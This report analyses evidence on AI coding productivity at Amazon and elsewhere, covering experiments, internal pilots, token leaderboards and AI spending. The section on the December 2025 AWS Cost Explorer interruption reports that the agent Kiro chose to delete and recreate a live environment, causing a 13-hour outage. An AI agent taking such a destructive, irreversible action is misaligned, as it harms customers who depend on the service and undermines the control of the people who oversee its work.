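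If developers hold back a few such tasks, an experiment can miss most of the benefit. Say a developer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each by hand and 4.75 with AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 42, a saving of 47.5%. If the developer submits only the eight smaller tasks, the measured saving is 5%.

Agents also made it harder to measure time, because people worked on something else while an agent ran and then struggled to say how long the task had taken. Some developers said the quality of their work, including how much they tested or documented it, depended on whether they had AI. Measuring only time misses this difference. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates and is changing the study's design. One option is to give everyone the same fixed tasks. Another is to assign each person to use AI for everything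 or for nothing, which would stop people from withholding tasks but might put off even more of those who like AI.

The benefit also seems to vary within the experiment. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, estimates speed-ups from about 5% to 25% depending on the task and the developer, compared with 6% overall. An attempt to allow for the missing people and tasks, using assumptions that deliberately favour AI, puts the overall speed-up at 20%.

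*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2024) combined three much larger experiments, at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, with 4,867 developers in total. The companies gave randomly chosen developers access to GitHub Copilot, which at the time mainly suggested the next lines of code. Using it raised the number of tasks they completed by 26%. The standard error was about 10 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. The researchers measured tasks mainly by proposed code changes, so the result is about throughput.

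All these experiments compare having AI with not having it, and none assigned some people to use it a little and others a lot. They can therefore help a manager decide whether a team at the 10th percentile of AI use should start, but they provide very little evidence on whether a team at the 90th should use more.

### What developers say about themselves

Survey estimates are larger. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the measure. Speed can increase more than value does. For example, someone might use AI to make five versions of a chart in the time one used to take, for a meeting that needs only one.

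The respondents also estimated that in March 2025, when the first experiment was finding a slowdown, AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable. They were a different group, so both results could be right. But METR's staff, who knew how wrong the developers in that experiment had been, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

DORA, a long-running research programme on how organisations deliver software, surveyed almost 5,000 people for its 2025 report. AI adoption went with faster delivery but also with more releases that caused problems. As AWS quotes it, the report describes AI as an "amplifier" that magnifies the strengths of good organisations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones.

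If DORA is right, the correlation in Amazon's memo could be real and still mislead managers. Strong teams would get a lot from their tokens and weak teams very little. A manager who told a weak team to catch up on AI use would be copying how much AI the strong teams use, without the strengths that make it useful.

### How Amazon arrived at its productivity figures

Amazon often says that developers spend little of their time writing code. In Kazuya's automatic transcript of a December 2025 talk, *Accelerate Developer Productivity with Amazon's Generative AI Approach*, the AWS solutions architect Alex Torres puts the share at 30%. Steve Tarcza, who leads StoreGen, a team that develops AI tools for the retail business, says Amazon's own studies found an even smaller share. Neither speaker explains how the share was measured.

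The figure limits how much developers can gain from faster coding. If coding takes 30% of a week and AI doubles its speed, the week's work takes 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85 weeks, so the developer can do about 18% more. If AI made coding instantaneous, the work would still take 0.70 weeks, and the gain would be only 43%. Liguori says she felt only 10% to 20% more productive with earlier generations of AI coding tools, which fits this calculation quite well.

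Anything larger has to come partly from the other 70%, which includes documents, meetings, support tickets and approvals. StoreGen therefore built an agent called AI Teammate, which follows a team's messages, answers questions about its software and turns feature requests into task lists. StoreGen began in March 2025 and aimed to make developers three times as fast at getting features to customers. Tarcza reports that by November "a subset" of teams was shipping four times as many features. That is impressive, but without the other teams' results, we can't tell whether those teams were typical of the pilot or only the best ones.

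Amazon says its cost of delivering software fell by 15.9% in 2024, which AWS credits to better automation, easier testing and centrally managed upgrades as well as AI assistants. In the same year, weekly deployments per builder rose by 18.3%. If the cost of a builder stayed the same, that increase alone would reduce the cost per deployment by 15.5%, since 1 ÷ 1.183 = 0.845. Most of the saving therefore seems to come from builders deploying more often, and it would be a real saving only if the additional deployments were as useful as the earlier ones.

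Amazon Science's nine-month study of the coding assistant Q Developer gives better evidence that AI itself made a difference. The researchers report that teams' code reviews and deployments sped up, and they regard the evidence as causal. The study compares each team with itself over time, so the effect can't come from some teams having always been better than others. But a team might start using AI in the same month it gets a better manager or an easier project, which could also speed up its work. The researchers don't report how large the effect was, and they measured how many people used the assistant, not how heavily they used it.

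According to AWS's *Amazon Q Developer just reached a $260 million dollar milestone*, the assistant helped Amazon move tens of thousands of applications to a newer version of the Java programming language, which saved over 4,500 years of developers' work and $260 million a year.

The company estimated the time by counting the dependencies it migrated (the separate pieces of code an application relies on) and assuming that each would take a developer a day or more by hand. At 230 working days a year, 4,500 years is roughly a million days. Hypothetically, 30,000 applications with 35 dependencies each would produce about that total at a day each. However, Amazon might never have paid for that much upgrade work. Any upgrade that engineers would otherwise have skipped saved no time, although it may well have been worth doing.

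The $260 million is easier to defend. Applications ran more efficiently on the new version, so Amazon needed fewer servers, and it estimated the saving from the number it removed. Upgrading by hand would have brought the same benefit, so the AI's contribution was to make so many upgrades practical. Of all Amazon's figures, this one comes closest to measuring an outcome, because removing unneeded servers keeps saving money regardless of how many tokens or code changes the upgrades took.

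### The frontier teams

The memo bases its correlation partly on rising productivity among Amazon's frontier teams. The article on HKU SPACE's website, by Swami Sivasubramanian, AWS's vice president for agentic AI, describes three pilots with such teams. Liguori discusses the same three in her talk. Two of the pilots count commits, or saved sets of changes to a program's code.

| Pilot | Conditions | What Amazon compared | Reported gain |
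|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock | Six senior engineers building a new system | Weekly commits per developer: 2 before, 40 during | About 20 times |
| Prime Video | Six engineers for ten days, with few meetings and no on-call duty | Commits: 96 normally, 556 during | Nearly 6 times |
| Amazon Stores | 50 ordinary teams doing their usual work for most of a year | Pace of releases to customers | Under 3 times for half the teams, a median of 4.5 times for the rest |

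The six-person Bedrock team finished in 76 days a project that Amazon had expected to take 30 people 12 to 18 months. That is about 15 person-months of work instead of at least 360. But the larger figure is only an estimate, and Amazon changed the team as well as adding AI. The six were specialists, including two Distinguished Engineers, and would probably have needed less time than expected even without AI.

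The Prime Video team also revised its forecast for a project from 90 weeks to 24, after a senior engineer had spent three weeks dividing the work into small, detailed tasks. According to HKU SPACE, the team attributed its gain to three 1.5-fold improvements, which multiply to about 3.4: faster routine work, uninterrupted concentration on difficult work, and instant access to expert knowledge through the agents. Without the concentration factor, which engineers can also get without AI if their meetings are cancelled, the gain is 2.25.

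The Stores pilot is the most useful of the three because its teams and conditions were normal. Its headline figure, a median gain of 4.5 times, applies only to the teams that reorganised their work, according to Kiro's *Frontier engineering teams don’t just adopt AI tools*, which promotes the tool many of the teams used. HKU SPACE gives the figure in a way that readers could take to cover the whole pilot. Since half the teams stayed below 3 times, the median for all 50 was probably not far above 3, which would still be a very large improvement.

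Both halves of the pilot had AI tools, so access to AI can't explain the difference. Liguori attributes it to how the teams worked. The more successful ones wrote down knowledge that their agents lacked, agreed on what a feature should do before any coding began, and set up tests that an agent could run by itself. For example, some replaced the live services that their tests relied on with imitations that ran on a laptop. An agent could then test and correct its work many times before an engineer had to look at it.

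The strength of this evidence depends on how Amazon formed the two groups. If it chose at random which teams should change their habits, the habits probably caused the gains. But if it sorted the teams by results and then interviewed the successful ones, the gains may have come from having more time, better code or a more patient manager. HKU SPACE mentions dividing the teams in half, and Liguori describes observation and interviews, but neither mentions a random choice.

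Both accounts also describe a slow start. Almost every team that Amazon interviewed became less productive while it prepared its code for agents, and Liguori talks about allowing two months for this. During that period, a team could use many tokens and deliver less than before, like a team that was tokenmaxxing. A manager who checked only that month's figures might stop the work shortly before it began to raise productivity.

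### More code is not always more value

Sivasubramanian acknowledges that AI has sped up how teams write software more than how they deliver it to customers. He writes that commits are surging, but the number of features in production has not kept pace.

Liguori gives an example of why. A product that once took 9 to 12 months to build might now take one or two. If a company still spends two months deciding whether to build it and two more approving the launch, the total falls from between 13 and 16 months to 5 or 6. The engineers work six to nine times as fast, but the product reaches the customer only about 2.6 times as fast, because the decisions still take four months, and using more tokens would not shorten them.

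Some of the extra code may also be worth less. In July, METR (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up researchers at Anthropic and listed reasons why a jump in code output might exaggerate the benefit. AI may write longer code to do the same job. It may make people more than 20 times as fast at low-stakes code that they would never have written before and that is only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. And because working with agents is fun, researchers may produce code that adds nothing to their research.

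The second reason alone can have a large effect. If an engineer used to write 1,000 lines a week and now writes another 7,000 that are a tenth as valuable, she produces eight times as much code, but its total value has risen by only 70%. She hasn't cheated or wasted her time, and she may be glad of the extra tools and charts. But a director who compared lines of code with tokens would find a strong correlation and greatly overestimate the benefit.

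METR calculated a speed-up of 2.33 to 2.66 times, even after assuming that AI speeds up low-stakes code more than important code. Anthropic itself estimated that its overall gain in research and development was "well short of" a factor of two. The size of the gain is open to dispute, but either figure could be consistent with a large improvement.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, studied the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For each accepted change, three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce it without AI. On a small but growing share of days, one person's contributions would have taken more than an estimated 24 hours to reproduce.

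This is a better measure than lines of code, because a thousand trivial lines should receive a low estimate. It suggests that some people, on some days, produce more than anyone could by hand, but it doesn't describe their typical day. The models also estimated only the effort behind each change, not whether anyone needed it. And people who build a coding agent for a living are likely to be unusually good at using one.

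At OpenAI, it is also hard to separate the effect of AI use from other causes. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter rose as more people adopted Codex, reaching a record in August. But the company had also acquired much more computing power, which lets people run more experiments whoever writes the code. The article also warns that 3.1 times as much running time for agents doesn't necessarily mean 3.1 times as much science.

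### Why the benefit depends on the task

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, also estimates how often agents finish particular kinds of work alone. Agents succeeded an estimated 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. The estimate was 25% for work on code that runs finished models and serves them to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

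Task length matters less than one might expect. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. With success rates rising this quickly, advice about which tasks to give an agent may be wrong within months, which supports the decision in the memo to leave it out of the role guideline.

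An agent with a 25% success rate can still save time, depending on how long it takes to instruct it and check its work. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and an engineer spends half an hour on instructions and checking, then does the task herself if the agent fails. With a 79% success rate, she spends an average of 0.5 + 0.21 × 3 = 1.13 hours. With 25%, she spends an average of 0.5 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.75 hours and saves only 15 minutes. If checking is harder and raises the half hour to an hour, the average at 25% rises to 3.25 hours, which is longer than doing the task by hand.

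In general, using the agent saves time if the success rate multiplied by the time the task takes by hand is greater than the time spent on instructions and checking. At a 25% success rate, instructions and checking for a three-hour task must take less than 45 minutes in total. This calculation underestimates agents a little, because a failed attempt may still contain something useful. It also leaves out the cost of the tokens.

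Two engineers could therefore use the same number of tokens and get very different results because one monitors experiments and the other writes code that must serve millions of customers. Many of Amazon's engineers do work closer to the second kind. A low success rate on such work would be the sort of finding that Amazon, in its memo, asks people to report.

Some teams may have a second agent check the first one's work, which uses more tokens with each round. But AI models tend to favour their own output, so the second agent may approve work that an experienced colleague would send back.

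A large AI bill can be worth paying on a suitable task. Suppose a company wants to rewrite an old program in a newer language, which would take five developers 18 months by hand. In an example for its customers, AWS puts the annual cost of a developer at $130,000, so the five would cost $975,000. If agents let them finish in four months with an AI bill of $100,000, the total would be about $317,000. The company would save money even if the work took a year.

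A rewrite suits agents because they can check their work against the original, as with AWS Emulator. An engineer inventing a new product could easily spend the same $100,000 building something that customers don't want.

### Average use, extra use and lasting results

The memo's claim is most believable for teams that use AI compared with teams that barely do. The company experiments, the Q Developer study and the Stores pilot all suggest that using AI increases output, and METR's second experiment provides weaker evidence of the same. The size of the gain varies greatly, partly because the tools improved between studies and partly because 26% more code changes and three times as many releases are different measures. For a team at the 10th percentile whose work suits agents, learning to use them is very probably worthwhile.

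There is much less support for pushing the heaviest users further. A correlation across teams describes what users get from AI on average, but a manager near the 90th percentile needs to know what the next thousand dollars of tokens will add. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that researchers at OpenAI use up to $23,000 of AI a day. OpenAI says its median researcher used $2,400 a day in October at list prices. The difference is about the daily cost of 40 developers at AWS's illustrative rate. Some researchers may well produce that much additional value, but OpenAI's figures for experiments and code don't show that they do, and a researcher with an unusually large project would use more tokens anyway.

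There is even less evidence on outcomes. Apart from the count of servers Amazon removed after its Java upgrades, nearly all the figures measure time, code changes or releases. Nobody followed the features from the Stores pilot for a year to see whether customers kept using them or how often engineers had to fix them.

Amazon is in a good position to find out. Liguori said in her talk that the company's challenge for 2026 was to extend the new way of working to the next 2,000 teams. Those teams can't all start at once, so if Amazon chose at random which went first, it could compare them with the teams still waiting. The comparison could include outages and abandoned features as well as releases.

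## What trouble had AI-assisted work caused at Amazon?

The memo predicts that targets for AI use will make software more complex and more expensive. It mentions no particular incident, but Amazon had several relevant ones between December 2025 and March 2026. An AWS service failed for 13 hours after engineers let a coding agent change it, a team in the retail division reported that duplicate tools were multiplying, and shoppers could not check out for nearly six hours. Amazon disputes how much AI was to blame for the outages.

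### Why duplicate tools multiplied

The report on duplicate tools, an internal document from February 2026 that Business Insider obtained, came from a team that oversees AI tools across the retail business. It is separate from the report on AI adoption. OraCore.dev's *Amazon’s AI push is creating internal duplication* quotes the team as writing, "AI is making our tool duplication problem worse." Engineers were creating duplicates faster and cleaning up fewer of them.

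Suppose three teams each build their own dashboard to show which deliveries are running late. Amazon then has to maintain three data feeds, three sets of access rules and three programs. If one dashboard counts a parcel as late after the promised hour and another after the promised day, managers will also argue about which figure is right.

Amazon's teams duplicated each other's tools before AI. The company organises its engineers into "two-pizza teams", small enough for two pizzas to feed, and All Things Distributed confirmed in June that it still does. These teams work independently, which saves them from waiting for one another but makes it hard for anyone to know what everyone else is building. The effort of building a tool used to limit the duplication. AI has cut the time needed from weeks to minutes, according to OraCore.dev, but engineers still have to search and ask around to find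 out what other teams have.

For example, suppose an engineer needs four hours to find out whether a suitable tool exists, and there is a 40% chance that one does. If building a new one takes 80 hours, looking first takes an average of 4 + 0.6 × 80 = 52 hours, which saves 28. If an agent can build the tool in one hour, looking first takes an average of 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6 hours, so building it right away is faster. Searching saves time if it takes less than the build time multiplied by the chance of finding a tool. That limit is 32 hours in the first case and 24 minutes in the second.

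Her decision makes sense for her but may be bad for Amazon, because it leaves out the upkeep. If the new tool needs an hour of attention every month for three years, it takes 37 hours in total, and a four-hour search is worthwhile again.

Amazon's older way of planning also gave people a chance to spot duplicate tools. Before building anything, a team would write a press release, a list of questions and answers, a description of the customer's experience and a user manual. A colleague who read the press release could point out that the tool already existed. An engineer who builds a working prototype overnight may not tell anyone until the next day.

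AI also reduces the pressure to retire old tools, according to *An internal Amazon document warns that AI is accelerating tool duplication* (Drecksler, 2026). One likely reason is that AI makes them easier to maintain. A team that spends two days a month repairing its tool has a good reason to switch to another team's version, but it may never get round to switching if an agent can do the repairs in an hour.

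The Bridge Chronicle's *Amazon Internal Report Warns of “AI Mess”* quotes the document as saying the problem is getting "worse from both directions". The two effects, faster creation of duplicate tools and slower retirement, multiply each other. Suppose a division has 100 duplicate tools and each month adds ten and retires 10%, so the number stays the same. If AI doubles the additions to 20 and halves the retirement rate to 5%, the number will rise to about 238 after a year and eventually settle at 400. Either change alone would eventually raise it to only 200.

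Some duplication is worth having. A team that gets exactly what it needs in an hour may be better off than one that waits months for changes to a shared tool, and a small program that someone uses once and deletes does little harm. Most of the damage comes from tools that people still rely on but no one maintains. The published accounts don't give the number of duplicates or what they cost, so the document is better evidence of the problem's direction than of its size.

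### Copies that outlast the original

The same document describes a problem with internal data. AI tools often make summaries, indexes and knowledge bases from a company's files and store them separately. If the owner later deletes a file or restricts access to it, the copies can remain.

An internal system called Spec Studio continued to show details of software after the owners had made those details private in Amazon's code repository, OraCore.dev reports. The owners might reasonably have assumed that changing the permissions on the original was enough. To remove every copy, Amazon would need a record of which copies came from which files, and each tool would have to check that record whenever a file changed. Duplicate tools make this harder, because three tools that summarise the same file leave three summaries to find.

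Amazon proposed using AI to identify duplicate tools and encourage teams to combine them. Drecksler doubts this will be easy because Amazon's teams are used to acting independently. A team that gives up its tool does the work of switching, while much of the benefit goes to others. AI could help more before anyone builds a tool. In the example above, an assistant that found existing tools in five minutes would bring the search well under the 24-minute limit, giving the engineer a reason to look again.

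### Kiro and the AWS interruption

The 13-hour interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on Amazon's cloud. It began in mid-December 2025, after engineers allowed Kiro to make changes. Four people told the Financial Times that the agent had concluded it should "delete and recreate the environment" (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*).

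An environment is the set of servers, databases and settings that software runs on. Rebuilding one can be a sensible way to clear a fault in a test copy that nobody else is using, but when customers depend on the environment, they lose the service until the rebuild is finished.

Employees said Kiro had the same permissions as the person operating it, and that the engineers didn't need the second person's approval that is normally required. They also described an earlier disruption involving Q Developer. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

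Amazon blamed the December interruption on "misconfigured access controls" and said the same problem could occur with any developer tool or a manual change. It had told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. The Decoder notes that the interruption affected one service in one of two regions in mainland China, and Amazon said no customers had contacted it about the problem. Afterwards, Amazon required peer review for access to live systems and gave staff more training.

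Kiro's access settings allowed it to delete the environment, but they don't explain why it chose to. A person with the same permissions could have done the same, though an experienced engineer would probably have hesitated. In *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, Orosz (2026) holds engineers responsible for setting limits on their agents, and compares blaming the agent to blaming a text editor for a bad edit. But he also points out that agents can do damage in ways developers don't expect until they have experienced it, and that companies encourage overuse when they push people to use agents for as much as possible. Amazon's remedy of tighter permissions makes sense on either view, since it protects systems from careless people as well as from agents.

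Amazon's account of the earlier incident is harder to follow. The company first told the Financial Times that user error caused both incidents and that the second had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its public reply a day after the article, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the disruption was in another part of the company, but Amazon didn't explain the difference.

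### The retail outages of March 2026

The next failures affected far more people. On 2 March, Amazon's checkout showed incorrect delivery times, which led to 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. Amazon reportedly lost another 6.3 million orders in an outage on 5 March. For about six hours that day, shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their account details. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the website had four serious incidents within a week.

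The outage lasted six hours, as much downtime as Vogels's 99.99% standard for checkout would allow in almost seven years, although it didn't affect every shopper. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon attributed it to "a software code deployment". Amazon's productivity measures count deployments, so this one presumably raised the total.

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the retail site's technology, told staff that the site's availability "has not been good recently". He asked them to attend a normally optional weekly operations meeting on 10 March. A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" in recent months with a "high blast radius", meaning that a single fault did widespread damage. It listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related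 outages*, and added that Amazon had not yet fully established good practices and safeguards for new uses of generative AI. The reference to AI-assisted changes was removed before the meeting, Roytburg reports, citing the Financial Times, which saw both versions of the note.

Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the cause was "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let one team's mistake spread further than it should have. Amazon has not said which outage this was.

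The briefing note and Amazon's reply conflict less than they first appear to. The note concerned a pattern that went back to the third quarter of 2025, while the reply covered a few outages within about a week. An "AI-assisted change" can also be one that a person made on an AI tool's advice, without any AI-written code. But "unrelated to AI" goes too far, because by Amazon's own account the engineer acted on bad advice from an AI tool. That advice helps explain the mistake, and weak safeguards explain why it did so much damage. A person could also have misread the old wiki, but might have noticed its date or asked a colleague.

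Nobody outside Amazon can say why the wording of the note changed. The writers may have decided that the evidence didn't support the original wording, or wanted to avoid an awkward subject.

### Other possible causes

Amazon had also been cutting staff, including 16,000 corporate jobs in January. Several engineers told the Financial Times that their units were dealing with more urgent incidents each day as a result. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more outages.

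Outages can also increase simply because engineers release more software. If one change in 100,000 causes a serious outage, a company that makes 200,000 changes a year should expect two serious outages a year. If agents help it make 600,000 changes, it should expect six, even though each change is as safe as before.

Amazon's main defence is that it has not seen compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools. Even if AI-assisted changes are no riskier than others, the total number of incidents could still rise if engineers make more changes. The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* points out that Amazon provided no data for an independent check. Amazon could do its own check using the written investigations of failures it produces through a process called Correction of Error. If AI assisted 60% of all changes, for example, finding that it also assisted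 60% of the changes behind incidents would show no sign of extra risk, but a figure of 90% would give Amazon reason to worry.

### "Controlled friction"

Treadwell responded by deliberately slowing some changes. Roytburg reports that he told staff Amazon would introduce "controlled friction" into deployments that affect the most important parts of the retail site. Internal documents described a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems, including those for orders and payments. Canadian Occupational Safety lists additional approvals, fuller records of each change and automated reliability checks among the requirements.

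Accounts conflict on whether Amazon had special rules for AI-assisted changes. According to the Financial Times, Treadwell's note required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for such changes. Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. The reset is consistent with that denial, since its checks seem to depend on which system someone is changing, not on whether AI helped. The reported approval rule conflicts with the denial, and the published accounts don't settle whether Treadwell proposed the rule and then dropped it or the newspaper misread the note.

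Rules based on which system a change affects are probably more practical. If an engineer asks an AI tool one question and then writes the change by hand, it is unclear whether the change counts as AI-assisted. It is much easier to tell whether a change affects payments.

The friction also conflicted with the retail division's goal of tripling how fast most teams release software. A checkout team that met the new requirements could have fallen further behind that target. Lukasz Olejnik, a cybersecurity consultant, told Rogelberg that he was making "an argument against speed for its own sake" and did not oppose deploying AI.

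### More code to review

Faster coding doesn't make people faster at checking code. *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line* (Jacobs, May 2025) summarised New York Times interviews with engineers who were spending less time thinking up solutions and more time reviewing what AI had written. Some felt like bystanders in their own jobs. Features that used to take a few weeks were often due in a few days, and some teams of about a dozen had shrunk by half but still had to produce as much code.

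Smaller teams and higher output both increase the time each engineer spends on review. Suppose a team of 12 makes 48 changes a week and each change needs an hour of careful review. Each person then reviews for four hours a week. If six people make the same number of changes, each reviews for eight hours. If those six then use agents to triple their output, each reviews for 24 hours, more than half the working week.

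The sign-off rule that the Financial Times described would concentrate this work further. If two of the six engineers were senior and everyone made the same number of changes, the other four would produce 96 changes a week. Each senior engineer would have to spend 48 hours a week on approvals alone, or approve changes without reading them properly.

Engineers also complained about the quality of what they had to check. One employee, whom People Matters calls Denny, told the Guardian about a piece of code on which reviewers left dozens of comments about errors and inconsistencies. The work took at least as long as before. He called many internal AI tools "half-baked" and said that people spent more time validating them than using them. Employees said many of the tools came out of hackathons, short events for building something quickly, which would also help explain the duplicates. Amazon responded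 that its AI tools can help people work more efficiently and can take over repetitive tasks.

Jassy gave a more favourable figure alongside the savings from upgrading old applications, saying that nearly 80% of AI-generated code reviews shipped without further changes, according to Jacobs. That is a good rate, but reviewers still have to read every change because they can't tell in advance which fifth will need correcting. Upgrades, like rewrites, are also easier to check than new features.

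One engineer told the New York Times that automating tasks such as testing software and drafting internal documents could deprive junior engineers of the knowledge they need for promotion. Amazon said that collaboration and experimentation remained important and that it meant AI to add to engineers' expertise, not replace it. If the engineer is right, Amazon could eventually have more AI-written code to review and fewer people able to review it well.

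In the two AI-linked incidents that Amazon has explained, Kiro deleted a live environment and the retail engineer followed bad advice. More careful code review might not have prevented either one. Limits on what one person or agent can change without approval would have been more useful.

### How well these events fit the memo's warning

The duplicate tools are the closest match to the memo's warning about cost and complexity. An engineer who builds a fourth dashboard uses more tokens and completes more code changes, so she scores well on the measures that the memo calls deeply flawed, but she leaves the company with more software to maintain. The outages match the warning less closely because they mainly concern permissions and safeguards. More complex systems are harder to change safely, but no published account traces these failures to complexity that AI had added.

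The memo does not cite any of these events, so it is only a guess that they influenced its writers, though engineers that senior could easily have learned about them.

Nobody has shown that tokenmaxxing caused the two incidents. The engineers involved seem to have been doing real work. The senior AWS employee said they had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention", which is the kind of task Amazon wants agents to take on. Amazon was already pressing developers to use AI every week by the time of the Cost Explorer failure, however, and that pressure may have encouraged people to trust agents too readily. Padding could also do real damage, for example if someone made a needless tool and never deleted it. But even if every employee stopped padding their token count, Amazon would still need to control what agents can do when people use them for real work.

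## How have other companies handled AI usage and its cost?

In early 2026, executives at several technology companies treated heavy AI use as a sign of a good engineer. By November, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Uber had all limited staff spending on AI or announced plans to, and Meta had told managers not to judge engineers by token counts. Amazon takes a middle position in its memo, warning against token targets but still recommending looking at the counts.

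### The case for unlimited use

Meta's Andrew Bosworth made the best-known argument against limiting token spending at a conference in February, according to the newsletter Engineering Leadership. His example was an engineer whose token spending matched his salary. If that engineer costs $200,000 a year and uses another $200,000 of tokens, Meta pays twice as much for five to ten times the work, by Bosworth's estimate. Each piece of work then costs 60% to 80% less, and a spending limit would only stop Meta from getting more work at that lower cost.

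Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wants engineers to use a minimum amount of tokens. In March he said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 did not use at least $250,000 of tokens a year, according to *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026). He imagined giving engineers tokens worth about half their base pay so that they could be "amplified 10 times". An engineer would have to become only one and a half times as productive to cover that cost. But Huang didn't explain why he chose half, and an engineer who needs $100,000 of tokens would have a reason to waste another $150,000 to reach the minimum.

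Andrej Karpathy, a former AI scientist at Tesla and OpenAI, gave a different reason on a podcast. He said the aim was to maximise "your token throughput and not be in the loop". An agent that works for 10 minutes and then waits 20 minutes for someone's approval is idle two thirds of the time. If an engineer writes tests that let the agent check its own work, it can do three times as much in the same period. Her higher token use is then a sign that she has removed the delay. The more successful teams in Amazon's Stores pilot did something similar.

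Bosworth's example doesn't justify unlimited spending, even if his figures are right. Suppose the engineer's work was worth $200,000 a year without AI, the first $50,000 of tokens raised that to $900,000, and the next $150,000 raised it to $1 million. Meta would gain $800,000 from $200,000 of tokens, but the last $150,000 would add only $100,000. Bosworth was also describing his best engineer, who probably gets more out of agents than most colleagues would.

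In an April memo, he warned staff against using AI for its own sake and told them that token use did not measure impact, according to 卜 in *亚马逊之后，Meta也限制AI使用量了！*, which relays reporting by The Information.

### Claudeonomics

By then, Meta employees had been competing on "Claudeonomics", a leaderboard that one of them had built and named after Anthropic's Claude models. It listed the 250 heaviest users among more than 85,000 staff and gave them titles such as "Cache Wizard". Neither Bosworth nor Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was among the 250.

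Total use exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per employee. That is roughly what Ege Erdil said one agent running full time uses in a week. The top user averaged 281 billion, which by the same estimate would take more than 90 agents running full time for the whole month. Munis reports that some employees left agents running for hours to raise their totals.

Estimates of Meta's cost vary widely. Orosz calculated that 60.2 trillion tokens would cost $900 million at Anthropic's public prices, or about $15 per million tokens. He thought Meta probably got a discount and might have paid something over $100 million. At $5 per million, the price Munis uses for the top user, the total would be about $300 million. The lower prices are probably closer, because most of an agent's tokens are ones it reads, and those are cheaper than the ones it writes.

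The leaderboard shut down two days after The Information reported on it in April. The reason given in its closing message was that its data had been shared outside the company. Meta told Munis that the employee had removed it without being asked, and waste wasn't mentioned in either explanation.

Meta's staff had a stronger reason to inflate their AI use than Amazon's. Amazon officially kept token statistics out of performance reviews, but Meta had announced that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" for 2026. In January, Meta also changed its review system to offer the best performers bonuses of 200% or more. According to 龙's *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, token use was one of hundreds of measures in Meta's performance system.

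In June, Meta told about 6,000 employees that its internal AI use was growing exponentially and would cost billions of dollars in 2026. *Tokenminimizing* (Mann, 2026) notes that the company had been pushing staff to adopt AI tools only weeks earlier. Individuals and teams had not been able to see their own usage, according to The Decoder's *Meta shifts from tokenmaxxing to token managing*. Meta built a dashboard called AI Gateway to show it to them, planned automatic alerts for sudden jumps in cost, and said it would introduce token budgets in 2027.

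### Why bills rose as tokens got cheaper

*Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies' AI bills had tripled even though the price per token had collapsed. For example, if the price falls to a quarter and each task takes twelve times as many tokens, the bill triples. Fortune (2026) reports that the research firm Gartner expects this pattern to continue, because agents need far more tokens per task and AI providers won't pass on all of their savings.

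The most enthusiastic companies were spending about $7,500 per employee a month on AI by June, according to research by the payments company Ramp cited in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026). That is $90,000 a year, or about 70% of the $130,000 that AWS uses as an example of a developer's annual cost.

Companies may also have chosen more expensive models. 卜 reports that an index of the average price customers pay for a million tokens more than doubled between December 2025 and May 2026, although individual models were getting cheaper. The index then fell for seven straight trading days in June. Around that time, OpenAI was considering large price cuts to win business customers.

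### Uber's budget and the $500 million month

Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said the company used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in the first four months of the year (IANS, *Microsoft cuts Claude Code access as AI coding costs surge*, 2026). According to People Matters, Uber had given Claude Code to around 5,000 engineers, and by April 84% to 95% of them were using it each month, at a cost of $500 to $2,000 each.

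An overrun like this shows that the forecast was wrong, but not that anyone wasted money. Spending a year's budget in four months means spending at three times the planned rate. If Uber had expected 30% of its engineers to use the tool and 90% did, the cost per user could still have matched the plan. Whether the extra spending was worthwhile depends on what the engineers built.

Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, called AI costs "harder to justify", according to Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* (2026), and said that Uber would have to discuss "token consumption and the associated cost versus headcount". heise online reports that it was unclear whether customers had got more useful features.

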